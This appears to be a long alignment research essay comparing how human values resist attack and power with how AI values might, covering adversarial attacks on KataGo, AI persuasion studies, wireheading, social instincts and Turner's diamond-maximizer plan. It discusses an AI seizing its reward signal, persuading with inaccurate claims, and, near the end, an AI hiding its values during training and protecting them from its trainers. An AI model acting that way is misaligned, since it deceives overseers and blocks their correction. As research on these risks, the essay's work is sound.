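| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Lost a few per cent | Lost 42% |
| Transformer | Lost 2.5% to the original (with less search) | Lost 78% |

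Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring, but in one, KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and the rules then prevented it from taking back what it needed. The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker used less than 5% of the computing power of the program hardened over nine rounds. It won 81% of games when that program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when the program examined 4,096.

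Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) got a more encouraging result in *ResTNet*. They mixed transformer layers with the older kind, and the original attacker's success rate fell from 70% to 24% in 720 games starting from 24 ring positions. But they didn't train a new attacker against the mixed network, and all three of the other defences also looked good until someone trained a new attacker against them. KataGo now supports transformers too, and they play better for the same computing power, but Tseng and colleagues' result gives little reason to think they remove the weakness. KataGo is undoubtedly strong in ordinary play. In 2026 Shin Jin-seo, one of the best players in the world, needed a two-stone head start to beat it two games to one.

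A novice can learn to avoid the ring from a short explanation, and all the variations are easy for people too. Human Go players do fall for tricks, such as *hamete*, moves that work only on someone who doesn't know the correct reply. But a person who understands why a trick works can usually recognise it in a new shape, while KataGo failed on new rings even after a lot of practice with old ones. This counts against Gao's word "naive", at least for how people understand a Go board.

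People may have a weakness like KataGo's with rings of stones, since nobody has let a program practise for millions of games against a human player whose memory was frozen. In a real match, a person would notice that something was wrong after losing the same way a few times, and ask a friend about it. People defend themselves partly by learning during an attack, which KataGo could not do.

### Losing an argument to a machine

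Persuasion comes closer to what people value. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how much further AI moved it.

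| Persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, and the best of them won £1,000. Forty-three of them were coached for eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Among people who initially opposed a statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person.

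AI won mainly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to a debater's length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Those limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Groups that made more of these claims were consistently more persuasive.

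Changing your mind after hearing 37 claims is sensible if they are true, but inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. People had almost no sense of which persuaders were making things up, since the correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and people's feeling that the persuader had lied was only 0.05. Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why making many claims is persuasive. People may treat the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, or more claims may just make them more likely to hear an argument that suits them. If the first explanation is right, people are relying on a kludge, because counting arguments works well enough only until somebody can produce them without effort.

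In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by 21.

The effects faded. When the researchers resurveyed people from the first three experiments five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect. People from the donation experiment got a new bonus after about four and a half months, and the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they gave. One conversation with a stranger seems to sway people for a while without much changing their underlying views or motives. The study can't show what a hundred conversations would do, or one with an AI that the person had come to trust. It also used paid volunteers, and the AIs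 followed a general persuasion strategy rather than searching for the message that would work best on each person.

### Electrodes and drugs

An electrode or a drug can act directly on a person's reward circuits, whereas an argument has to go through her understanding to change what she wants. In 1986, the neurologist Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a 48-year-old woman with an electrode implanted in her thalamus, deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. The stimulation also produced erotic sensations, along with some anxiety. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and tampered with the device to get more current. At times she begged her family to keep it from her, then demanded it back.

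This case is about as close to literal wireheading as any documented in humans, and it shows that wireheading can override an ordinary adult's values. Her pleas to her family suggest that she still had her old values, but that they were too weak to control what she did when the dial was within reach.

One patient can't show how common this would be, but there is much better evidence for drugs. The table gives the share of people in the United States who became dependent at some point after trying each drug. *Dependence* means, roughly, that someone keeps taking a drug despite the harm, can't cut down, and gives up other activities for it. The first column comes from a survey of about 8,000 people that James Anthony and colleagues published in 1994. The second comes from a larger survey, which Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues used in 2011 to estimate the lifetime chance of becoming dependent.

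| Drug | Dependent by the time of the survey (1994) | Estimated over a lifetime (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco or nicotine | 32% | 68% |
| Heroin | 23% | Not estimated |
| Cocaine | 17% | 21% |
| Alcohol | 15% | 23% |
| Cannabis | 9% | 9% |

People who try heroin are not a random sample, and surveys miss those who died from it, so the risk for an average person could be higher or lower. Still, these rates are the clearest support for Gao's description. They show that human motivation is not airtight, because it often fails even against nicotine, which nobody designed to defeat it. The tobacco plant makes nicotine to poison insects, and it happens to fit receptors in the human brain.

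The failures are also often temporary. Using the same large survey, Lopez-Quintero and colleagues estimated that most people who become dependent on nicotine, alcohol, cannabis or cocaine eventually stop meeting the definition, although with nicotine it takes about 26 years for half of them to do so. Drug use can lose people money, health and friends, and these losses give them repeated chances to put their other values first. An agent that had seized control of its own reward signal might face no such losses.

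### Why most people don't go looking

Most people have never tried heroin, and hardly anyone asks a surgeon for an electrode to stimulate the brain's reward circuits. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that this is because reward shapes what an agent comes to value, but the agent won't necessarily value reward itself. A child who gets sugar from biscuits comes to want biscuits. If someone later tells her about a drug that would activate the same circuits more strongly, she has no experience with it that would make her want it. She judges the idea by her existing values, and if she foresees that the drug would make her stop caring about her dog and her friends, those values count against taking it.

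Turner's account fits the high rates of dependence as well as the refusals. Before someone tries the drug, reward has never strengthened any thought of taking it. Afterwards it has, so the next dose looks more attractive. The protection he describes therefore works mainly before the first dose.

In an online discussion of reward, Byrnes gave a machine version, in which an agent gets reward whenever somebody presses a red button on the wall. The agent will probably come to want the button pressed, and may try to take control of it. But it won't necessarily break open the wall and join the wires behind the button, even if it knows exactly how they work. From its point of view, that would destroy the button's purpose and change its own wants for the worse. If it did join the wires once, though, it would probably want to do so again.

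The other participant thought this was too delicate. They argued that a very stupid agent would be satisfied with a video of the button, a cleverer one would care about the button itself, and one slightly cleverer still would see that the button matters only because of the wire. Byrnes answered that an agent that keeps learning would soon lose interest in the video because it brings no reward. He also denied that understanding the wire is enough to make an agent want it, just as learning how a drug works doesn't get people hooked on it.

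Lack of access is a simpler explanation for people's restraint. Heroin is illegal, expensive and often impure, and no reputable surgeon will put an electrode in a healthy brain just for pleasure. One defender of shard theory pointed out that millions of people know about such electrodes and some could afford full-time carers, yet he knew of nobody who had got one for pleasure. This is weak evidence about people's values, because the operation is dangerous and some neuroscientists doubt that stimulation produces much pleasure, as opposed to a strong urge for more of it.

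Heroin was cheap and pure in Vietnam, and American soldiers could easily get it. According to the sociologist Lee Robins, who studied them after their return, about a third had tried it and about a fifth had become addicted to heroin or opium. Nobody would have expected such rates from the same men at home. But only about 12% of those who had been addicted became addicted again in their first three years back, although about half took narcotics again. A drop in supply can't fully explain this, because many of them could still get the drug. They had also left a war and gone back to their families and jobs.

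Anaesthetists are a better test of whether access and knowledge are enough to lead people to take drugs. They handle strong opioids such as fentanyl every day and know in detail how these affect the brain. David Warner and colleagues (2013) studied 44,612 doctors who trained in anaesthesia in the United States between 1975 and 2009, and found evidence of a substance use disorder during training in 384 of them, or slightly under 1%. The true figure must be higher, since many cases go undetected. Trainees who steal fentanyl also risk their careers, so the result doesn't show what they would do if they could take it without consequences. But if people avoided drugs only because they couldn't get them, we would expect far more than 1% of these doctors to have developed a disorder.

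So both lack of access and existing values protect people. The objection is right about Vietnam, but Turner's explanation fits the anaesthetists better. Both explanations leave out that the two groups also had a warning from other people's experience. People know what heroin does because they have seen or read about its effects on others, while the first people to encounter a new drug have no such warning.

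Miller thought that shard theorists made the problem seem too easy by counting only wires in the brain as wire-heading. He called people "the world champions at wire-heading", and pointed to the billions who spend hours a day on social media, television dramas and video games. Not all of these are clearly wire-heading, since someone who plays chess online may simply like chess. But a lonely man who watches the same comedy every night for the company of its characters usually knows that he is getting some of the reward of friendship without the friends.

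### Attackers that nobody has faced

Social media is also the nearest thing so far to a large-scale automated search for human weaknesses. A firm can show two versions of an app to a million people and keep whichever holds them longer, though it can't question one person a million times. This finds weaknesses that many people share. In an experiment with about 2,000 Americans, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022) paid some to use their phones less and let some set limits on their own use. They estimated that self-control problems cause about 31% of social media use. Most of the people affected still go to work and feed their children. This fits "works often enough" quite well, under an attack that is persistent but not very clever.

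Every attacker in human history has been about as intelligent as the people under attack. Victims could compare notes and warn their children, and governments could ban the worst products. This history doesn't show how people would hold up against an attacker that understood them much better than they understand themselves. Such an attacker could build a model of a woman from everything she had ever written, rehearse a conversation with the model a million times, and then talk to her only once, so she would have no chance to learn from the earlier attempts. Perhaps nothing it could say would make her abandon her brother. But KataGo's ordinary games didn't reveal that it misjudged ring-shaped groups of stones, and a record of ordinary human life may be equally uninformative about the worst case.

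The worry is greater for a machine built to acquire values as people do. A person is protected partly because nobody can copy her brain, compute its gradients or reset it to before she became suspicious. Anyone who held the machine's weights could do all three to the machine.

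## Why people treat one another well, and whether power would end it

Anyone who holds a machine's weights has complete power over it. People have nearly as much power over infants and pets, and how they use that power is evidence about whether decent values last when the other side can't retaliate.

There are two common explanations of why people mostly treat each other well. One is that they have innate motives to care about others and about what others think of them. The other is that they live among people roughly as strong as themselves, who share norms and punish anyone who breaks them. Someone who became far stronger than everyone else might stay kind if innate motives matter most, but his kindness should fade if punishment matters most, because he would no longer have to fear it.

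### Rewards for what other people feel

Byrnes has a detailed theory of the innate motives. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he proposed that the steering subsystem, which produces rewards for things like food and warmth, also produces them in response to other people's feelings.

For this to work, the brain has to notice that another person is there. Byrnes thinks that innate detectors respond to faces, voices, gaits and soft touch, and that one of the learned predictors produces the same response when someone only thinks about a friend in another town. The brain also needs some sign of how the friend feels, which it gets by briefly simulating her feelings.

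The reward then depends on whether the brain currently treats her as a friend or an enemy. It also depends on how strongly the body reacts to her, for instance with a faster heartbeat, which reflects how important she seems. Byrnes doesn't give a formula, but his description amounts to roughly

$$r = f \cdot a \cdot v,$$

where $r$ is the reward, $v$ is how good or bad she seems to feel, $a$ is the strength of the bodily reaction, and $f$ is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. If a friend is in pain, $v$ is negative and so is the reward. If an enemy is in pain, both $f$ and $v$ are negative, so the reward is positive.

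The effects also depend on whether the other person is thinking about you. *Social drives 1* (2025) names the four combinations.

| | She isn't thinking about you | She is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want her to be happy | Approval Reward: you want her to like and admire you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want her to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

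In this theory, a thought can trigger reward by itself. Byrnes explains why with the example of a spider. Genes can build a circuit that makes the sight of a big spider unpleasant. But if only the sight were unpleasant, people would learn to close their eyes and feel fine with the spider still in the room. So the brain also has to produce the bad feeling when a person merely believes a spider is nearby. Sympathy works the same way. A woman who hears that her friend has broken his leg feels bad even though she can't see him, and she will feel better if she can help.

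People also respond to approval they only imagine. A man who returns a lost wallet can imagine how his friends would react if they knew, and the thought is slightly rewarding. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes guesses that some people do this 10,000 times a day, and he thinks this is what pride is. Pride can also help people stick to long plans. Someone saving for a car has to wait months to get it, but can feel proud of saving from the first week. The approval people imagine depends on what their friends and heroes admire, so they pick up the norms of those around them and often follow them when nobody is watching.

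Developers usually reward AI systems differently from how brains reward people. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. A developer can penalize only the lies she detects, so both penalties can teach the AI not to get caught. A person's reward circuits are inside her head, so they can respond to what she believes she is doing. Byrnes illustrates this with an all-powerful being who offers to get his spouse a bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a planet of billions of peaceful aliens. He wouldn't press it, even though no one would ever know.

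The same circuit can make people cruel. In the discussion under *Social drives 2*, Byrnes suggested that the brain starts to treat people as enemies when they make one's life worse. If Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth talks their parents into sushi, Alice may get angry and want to punish her. Everyone learns from such scenes that people get angry about things they dislike, so someone can impress an honest friend by getting angry at liars. Byrnes admitted that he hadn't worked out in detail what turns a friend into an enemy.

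Sympathy can also lead people to neglect those who suffer, because helping isn't the only way to end the bad feeling. People can look away, stop seeing the sufferer as a person, decide that he is an enemy or unimportant, or persuade themselves that he is doing fine. Byrnes compares this to litter in a park. He might pick up a single piece, but if somebody had emptied a dumpster on the grass, he would go to another part of the park.

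Experiments support this part of the theory. In one game, a player chooses between $6 and $5 for himself without knowing whether taking the $6 will cost another player money. He can find out for free by clicking a button. Linh Vu and colleagues (2023) combined 22 studies of this kind of choice and found that 40% of people chose not to find out. People were also less generous when they could avoid the information than when they got it automatically.

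Nobody has found the circuit. Byrnes suspects the switch between friend and enemy consists of two of the hundreds of small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus that no one has studied yet. His theory fits much of everyday life, but it would be more convincing if it had predicted something people didn't already know.

### What the human example proves

Many alignment researchers expect a capable agent trained by reward to be ruthless, pursuing its goals with no regard for anyone else. Byrnes expects this too, unless somebody designs the reward to prevent it. But people also learn from reward, and most aren't ruthless. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes therefore describes human social instincts as an apparent existence proof that some reward functions produce agents that aren't ruthless.

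This is a good argument that such reward functions are possible. It shows less about powerful agents, because the people in question had human bodies and childhoods, and nearly all of them were about as strong as their neighbours. Byrnes himself says that the human reward function leads to compassion and norm-following "at least, sometimes".

Byrnes concedes much more in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). An AI wouldn't grow up at human speed or in a human culture, so the same drives might lead to different behaviour. It might care too little about people, or so much about teddy bears that it gave them resources people needed. Sympathy alone could lead a powerful agent to strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, because the drug would make them feel good. In people, the wish for approval works against such ideas, but Byrnes doesn't know how to balance the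 two drives. He says he hates his own favourite plan and expects it to fail, but that the others he can think of seem worse.

He does have one general reason for hope, which is that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently humanlike AIs probably can too. If people can't, we are in trouble whatever we build. But people might manage it only because they restrain one another, in which case a humanlike AI that nobody could restrain might still fail.

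### Kindness as an accident of evolution

Soares thinks that human kindness depended on too many accidents for an AI to acquire it in a similar way. In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), he argues that kind people had more children, presumably because others trusted and formed alliances with them. But an agent can earn trust without being kind, for example by building a record of honesty or letting others inspect its thinking.

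Even if an AI came to share people's goals to some extent, many details would still matter, such as how much weight it gave those goals, how long its patience lasted and what kinds of cheating it noticed. Evolution settled these details one way for humans, and Soares expects that most other ways would produce something we wouldn't recognize as kindness. People know that power corrupts and can guard against it, but an AI might be corrupted by a slightly different kind of power that nobody had thought to guard against.

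He also suspects that empathy depends on a quirk of the brain. People probably use the machinery that runs their own minds to imagine other people's, so imagining someone else's pain hurts. An AI with nothing like pain, or with a separate way of modelling people, might understand suffering and not mind it. Finally, an AI might change its values when it thinks about them. Suppose it notices that it is kind to people in front of its camera but not to people far away. It might decide to care about neither group, where a person might decide to care about both.

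Byrnes doesn't think shared machinery would be enough for empathy even in people. In *Against empathy-by-default*, he disputes the AI researcher Beren Millidge's view that empathy arises naturally from how brains learn about reward. He points out that people easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. By the same process, a child would soon learn that she isn't hurt when another child grazes a knee. He concludes that empathy lasts only because innate circuits keep rewarding it. If so, developers can't expect an AI to acquire empathy just by learning about people.

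One commenter who broadly supported shard theory agreed with Soares that kindness won't appear by default. But he thought anyone who understood the finished brain could ignore the evolutionary history, because they could copy the machinery without repeating the process that produced it. If empathy requires an agent to model others as it models itself, designers could build it to do that. Like Turner, he expected an agent to protect a value that it already had and approved of, but he accepted that it would be hard to establish altruism as such a value.

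This answers the argument from history but not the argument from detail, because an engineer has to know which details to copy. Byrnes thought giving an AI exactly the human drives would almost certainly be a very bad plan, and wanted to understand them well enough to adapt them. Wentworth thought niceness and cooperation might be natural abstractions, which would make the details less important, but he agreed with Soares that the human versions might be specific to a world where most minds are human.

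### Paying to punish a stranger

Being kind also benefits the kind person, at least among equals. A commenter under *The curious case of pretty good human inner outer alignment* explained human niceness using the work of philosopher Brian Skyrms. Genes spread from place to place, so individuals who cooperate mostly have cooperative neighbours, and the same individuals meet repeatedly. The commenter doubted that this would apply to a powerful AI, which wouldn't share that history with us.

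Suppose that cheating a partner gains someone $g$ today but costs him $\ell$ at every later meeting, because the partner stops cooperating. If the chance of another meeting is always $\delta$, he can expect $\delta/(1-\delta)$ more meetings, so cheating doesn't pay when

$$g < \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,\ell.$$

Someone with a 90% chance of meeting his partner again each time can expect nine more meetings, so cheating is worthwhile only if it gains him more than nine times $\ell$, the amount he loses per meeting when the partner stops cooperating. But if he can get everything he wants without the partner, $\ell$ is zero, and any gain from cheating is worth taking, however often they meet.

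In larger groups, people often cooperate because others punish those who don't. The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter studied this in a 2002 experiment with 240 students. In each round, four people got 20 units of money each and chose how much to put into a common project. Each unit in the project paid 0.4 units to every member of the group, so a person who contributed $c_i$ earned

$$20 - c_i + 0.4\sum_j c_j.$$

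If all four contributed everything, each earned 32. A person who contributed nothing while the other three gave everything earned 44, and each of the others earned 24. The groups changed every round so that nobody met the same person twice.

Without punishment, cooperation collapsed, and by the sixth and last round 59% of people contributed nothing. When people could see what the others had contributed and pay one unit to take three from any of them, 39% contributed all 20 units in the last round and 78% contributed at least 15. In a similar experiment that Fehr and Gächter published in 2000, some groups stayed together for ten rounds. In the last round, about 80% of their members contributed everything with punishment, while about half contributed nothing without it.

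Participants in the 2002 experiment had nothing to gain from punishing others, since they would never meet them again. Even so, 84% punished somebody at least once, and participants reported that people who contributed little made them angry. The two explanations are hard to separate because norms keep people cooperating, but people enforce those norms partly out of motives like the anger that Byrnes describes. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* also connects the two, arguing that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history, and that this helps norms spread.

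Punishment deters people only if it takes enough away from them. In the example above, the person who contributed nothing gained 12 units by doing so, and the others could remove that gain by spending four units between them. If each unit they spent removed only a hundredth of a unit, they would need 1,200, and they have 72. Nikos Nikiforakis and Hans-Theo Normann (2008) varied how much damage a unit of punishment did. Contributions rose with the damage, and when a unit spent took only one unit from the target, punishment couldn't stop cooperation from declining. This is the clearest experimental reason to expect that norms would fail to restrain a much stronger agent that didn't already want to follow them.

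Punishment can also support bad norms. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the experiment in 16 cities around the world. In some of them, people often punished those who had contributed more than the punishers themselves. When participants could punish one another, average contributions ranged from about 6 units out of 20 in Athens to 18 in Boston. The wish for approval can support bad norms too. For example, a slave owner whose friends all own slaves can be proud of how he runs his plantation.

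### What institutions add

The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield argues that social processes do much to align people. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), she and Dylan Hadfield-Menell point out that no contract can cover every situation. Suppose a firm pays a worker to carry boxes across a room, and one day there is a vase in her way. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around the vase because she knows that her employer, her workmates and a court would expect her to. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. Hadfield and Hadfield-Menell conclude that an AI needs some way to learn, as people do, what a community would add to its instructions.

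A paper from the UK AI Security Institute makes the related point that institutions make it tolerably safe to delegate work to other people. For example, a family can give its savings to an accountant it has never met. It doesn't need to know whether he is honest, because auditors may check his work, his profession can expel him and a court can send him to prison. On this view, people have made it safe enough to rely on agents who may not be good, without ever solving the problem of making one agent reliably good.

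Byrnes replies that institutions can't do this alone. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he imagines a homeowner with a burglar alarm. If everybody were looking for a chance to steal, she would have to worry that the firm that installed it, and the people who recommended the firm, were in on a plot. He estimates that about 99% of people intrinsically want to follow and enforce norms, so they can deal with the other 1%. He adds that a good constitution doesn't by itself make a corrupt country work like Switzerland.

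The 99% is a guess, but the point fits Fehr and Gächter's punishers, who paid to enforce a norm when it did them no good. It also makes institutions less reassuring as a way to control AI. If Byrnes is right about how developers are likely to build AI, institutions would have to work in a population whose strongest members cared about norms only as obstacles.

### When one side can't retaliate

In the *dictator game*, the simplest experiment on unequal power, one person gets some money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. Christoph Engel (2011) combined more than 100 studies of the game and found that people gave away 28% of the money on average, and 36% gave nothing. But when John List (2007) also let people take money from the stranger, the share who gave anything fell from 71% to 10%, and more than 40% took as much as they could. Much of the usual giving therefore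 seems to depend on what people think is appropriate in the situation.

Diplomats in New York provide a test outside the laboratory, because until late 2002 diplomatic immunity let them ignore parking fines. Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel found that Kuwait's diplomats each ran up nearly 250 unpaid tickets a year, while those from Norway and Sweden had almost none. Diplomats from more corrupt countries generally had more tickets. When the city began taking away offenders' diplomatic number plates, unpaid tickets fell by about 98%. So some people kept to a norm for years without any threat of punishment, and many others began to follow it once they could be punished. However, the Scandinavians may have worried about what their colleagues would think, and they had little to gain from parking illegally.

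Parents have much more power over a baby than a diplomat has over other drivers. A baby can't punish its parents, but most parents get up in the night to care for it anyway. Scientific American's *The Good and Bad of Empathy* reports that the tendency to share others' feelings evolved in the context of parental care and group living, so innate motives should be strongest in parenting. The law also protects children, but it can't explain why most parents do far more than it requires.

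Stepfathers have similar power and live under the same laws, so comparing them with genetic fathers might show how much attachment matters. Martin Daly and Margo Wilson reported that stepfathers killed young children at more than 100 times the rate of genetic fathers. Gavin Nobes and colleagues (2019) checked this with newer British data and found about 16 times the rate, or about six times after adjusting for the fathers' ages. They found no difference for children over four. Such killings are extremely rare in both groups, and men who become stepfathers may differ in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about ordinary stepfathers.

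People treat animals far less consistently. Many owners pay for surgery on an old dog, but people also kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, including pigs, which are about as clever as dogs. The animals can't retaliate in either case, but owners live with their dogs and most people never see the pigs. Byrnes says that people by and large want animals to do well when it requires no sacrifice, which seems about right.

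People may also avoid feeling sympathy when it would be inconvenient. Brock Bastian and colleagues (2012) asked meat eaters to rate the mental abilities of a sheep or a cow. They gave the animal lower ratings after reading that it would be slaughtered for food than after reading that it would live out in a field. The experiment was small, but the result is what Byrnes's theory predicts. According to a later discussion of his views, Christiano has argued that AI could plausibly be at least somewhat nice to people, as people are somewhat nice to animals. If AI treated people the way people treat animals, it might give a good life to those it found charming and very little to the rest.

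Laws against animal cruelty show that norms can protect a group with no power of its own. These laws passed because some people cared about animals and had enough influence over other people. Powerful AIs might restrain one another on our behalf in the same way, but only if some of them already cared about us.

Leopold II had limited power in Belgium and unlimited power in the Congo. As king of the Belgians, he had to work with an elected parliament, and during his reign Belgium restricted child labour and gave more men the vote. From 1885 to 1908 he also owned the Congo Free State, where his agents used murder, mutilation and hostage-taking to force people to collect rubber, and millions may have died. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita attributes the contrast to the different constraints on Leopold, since the same man ruled in both places. But Leopold never visited the Congo,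 and he and his agents thought of its people as inferior. Byrnes thinks distance and contempt are two of the ways people switch off sympathy, so the case also fits his theory.

### Whether power corrupts

The most famous experiment on power is weak evidence that power makes people cruel. In 1971, Philip Zimbardo had students play guards and prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford University, and stopped the experiment after six days because the guards had become cruel. Thibault Le Texier (2019) found in the archives that the experimenters had told the guards how to treat the prisoners. When Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran a similar study with the BBC, the guards were reluctant to use their power, and the prisoners ended their rule.

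Smaller experiments haven't held up well either. Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2006) asked people to remember either having power over someone or someone having power over them, and then to draw an E on their own foreheads. Of those who remembered having power, 33% drew the E so that it looked backwards to everyone else, compared with 12% of the others. The researchers concluded that power makes people worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. But this experiment had only 57 participants, and Charles Ebersole and colleagues (2016) found no effect when they repeated one of the paper's experiments with students at 20 universities.

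Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) produced better evidence by giving leaders control over real payments to themselves and their followers. Across two studies with 718 people, leaders who had more followers or more freedom to choose were more likely to enrich themselves at their group's expense. Those who scored high on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. These short experiments with small sums can't show what decades of real power do, but they suggest that how people behave with little power doesn't reliably predict how they will behave with more.

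Byrnes shares this worry and argues both sides of it in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A pessimist would say this deters him only because he might get caught. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody would detect, so it would never imagine getting caught. If it wanted admiration, it might rewire people's brains to make them adore it. The pessimist adds that people tend to start behaving badly when they have unchecked power or are isolated.

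An optimist would answer that the fear of getting caught isn't what matters most. Byrnes happily disagrees with people in public when he is sure he is right, even if they will think less of him for it. He hates the idea of lying even to somebody who wouldn't mind, because he cares about being an honest person. People can also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, whose approval nobody can win by tampering with its brain.

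The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew as a powerful man who stayed decent. Lee governed Singapore for about 30 years and, according to Byrnes, remained fairly sane and humble. He is a debatable example, because his government also held political opponents for years without trial. Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the agent acquires them in the right way.

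Pride of this kind would still depend on whose approval the agent imagined. One commenter under Byrnes's 2025 essay reported that he had replaced his imagined audience with a fictional person he chose. He said he soon began to feel proud of acting in his own interest, as he rarely had before, and the deaths of people he loved stopped affecting him much. This is one man's account of himself, but an AI that could edit its own mind could do the same far more thoroughly.

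### People who feel little sympathy

By strict measures, roughly one adult in 100 is a psychopath, with little guilt or concern for others. Psychopaths face the same laws and social disapproval as everyone else, yet they make up a much larger share of prisoners than of the general population. This would be hard to explain if norms and punishment were the only reasons people behave decently.

Genes seem to be part of the reason people treat one another well. Essi Viding and colleagues (2005) studied nearly 3,700 pairs of seven-year-old twins in Britain and attributed to genes about two-thirds of the difference between extremely callous children and the rest. This suggests that something innate affects how much a child comes to care about others, but it doesn't show what that is.

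Byrnes thinks there are two main types of people diagnosed with antisocial personality disorder. Some have something like an anger disorder. Others are closer to the popular idea of a psychopath, and their bodies react unusually weakly to things in general. In the rough formula above, their $a$ is close to zero, so the feelings and opinions of other people, whether friends or enemies, produce almost no reward. Byrnes describes these ideas as speculative.

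A brain-scanning study by Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) fits the idea that psychopaths can share other people's feelings but don't do so spontaneously. The researchers showed 18 psychopathic offenders films of one hand stroking, hitting or pushing away another. Brain areas that respond when people are touched in these ways themselves were less active in the offenders than in other men. But when the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films were feeling, most of the difference disappeared. Many psychopaths also understand other people well enough to manipulate them. An AI could similarly have an excellent model of human feelings that gave it no reason to be kind.

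Abigail Marsh and colleagues (2014) studied people at the other extreme, 19 Americans who had each given a kidney to a stranger. The donors' amygdalas, which help the brain respond to fear, were slightly larger than those of 20 other people and responded more strongly to frightened faces. Earlier studies had found the reverse in psychopaths. The study was small, so the result is tentative, but part of the variation that the ten-bits argument relies on may come from how strongly people react to others' distress. Fear of punishment doesn't easily explain the donations, because the recipients couldn't have forced the donors to give and most of the donors had never met them. But the donors had no more power than anyone else, so the study doesn't show whether their concern for strangers would last if they became very powerful.

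## Attempts to reproduce the human solution in machines

A developer can try to test whether a machine's values survive an increase in capability by giving it values, making it more capable and testing it again. Nobody can make a person vastly more capable to run the same test. To give the machine human-like values, the developer could copy the process that forms them in people, by rewarding the machine much as experience rewards a child. Or she could copy the results of that process, by training the machine on human writing, which is full of people keeping promises and feeling guilty. Turner and Pope were considering the first approach in 2022. Most of the evidence since then concerns the second, because language models start by learning from human text.

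### A plan for an AI that wants diamonds

Later in 2022, Turner described how ordinary training methods might produce an AI that makes many diamonds. He wrote the plan as a story and said he had invented many of its details. Turner counts the outcome as a success even though the AI kills everyone, because the aim is only to get an AI that cares about what its designer chose.

The AI first learns to predict pictures, text and other data, and to copy how people move. The data contains many diamonds, including scenes of people walking towards diamonds because they want them. By the end of this stage, the AI should have a concept of a diamond. Rewards come only afterwards, as they do in shard theory's account of how people acquire many of their values.

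Trainers then reward the AI for approaching diamonds. Turner expects this to strengthen something like "if there's a diamond, go to it", because the AI already has a concept of diamonds that is active whenever the reward arrives. To keep the AI from learning "go to shiny things" instead, the trainers replace the diamond with other objects and penalize the AI for approaching those. They have to do this early, because an AI that liked shiny things and understood its training could avoid them for a while to stop the trainers from changing it.

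The tasks then get harder. The AI starts by walking to a diamond, then has to win simulated chess games, and later has to solve increasingly difficult real-world mazes, with a diamond at the end of each task. The trainers also offer gambles, such as a choice between two diamonds for certain and a 50% chance of five, and reward the AI for choosing the option that yields more diamonds on average. Many influences on the AI's choices grow stronger, but Turner expects the one that steers it toward diamonds to grow most, because a diamond is present every time the AI is rewarded. Eventually the AI understands its own training well enough to protect its values.

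Soares objected that training on diamonds alone would produce an unintelligent robot that walks towards diamonds. To make it intelligent, the trainers would have to set tasks that require thought, and the rewards would strengthen whatever helped with those tasks, such as an interest in understanding the world. In the discussion under *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Turner replied that his plan already included such tasks. He agreed that the AI would acquire other values too, but he only needed diamonds to be among its strongest values.

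Turner's reply leaves open whether the AI would come to value diamonds, solving problems, or both. A child who gets a biscuit for every puzzle she solves may come to love the puzzles as well as the biscuits. Every task in Turner's plan ends with a diamond, but the AI also has to solve a problem each time, so both are present when the reward arrives.

Soares also expected the AI to acquire values that only resemble the intended one, such as a liking for glittering things or for being near diamonds. Turner agreed that this was a main way the plan could fail, but thought fairly simple changes to the training might prevent it. Another critic pointed out that the AI could learn any simple pattern in its trainers' mistakes. For instance, if glass fakes reliably fool the trainers, "things people take for diamonds" predicts the rewards better than "diamonds".

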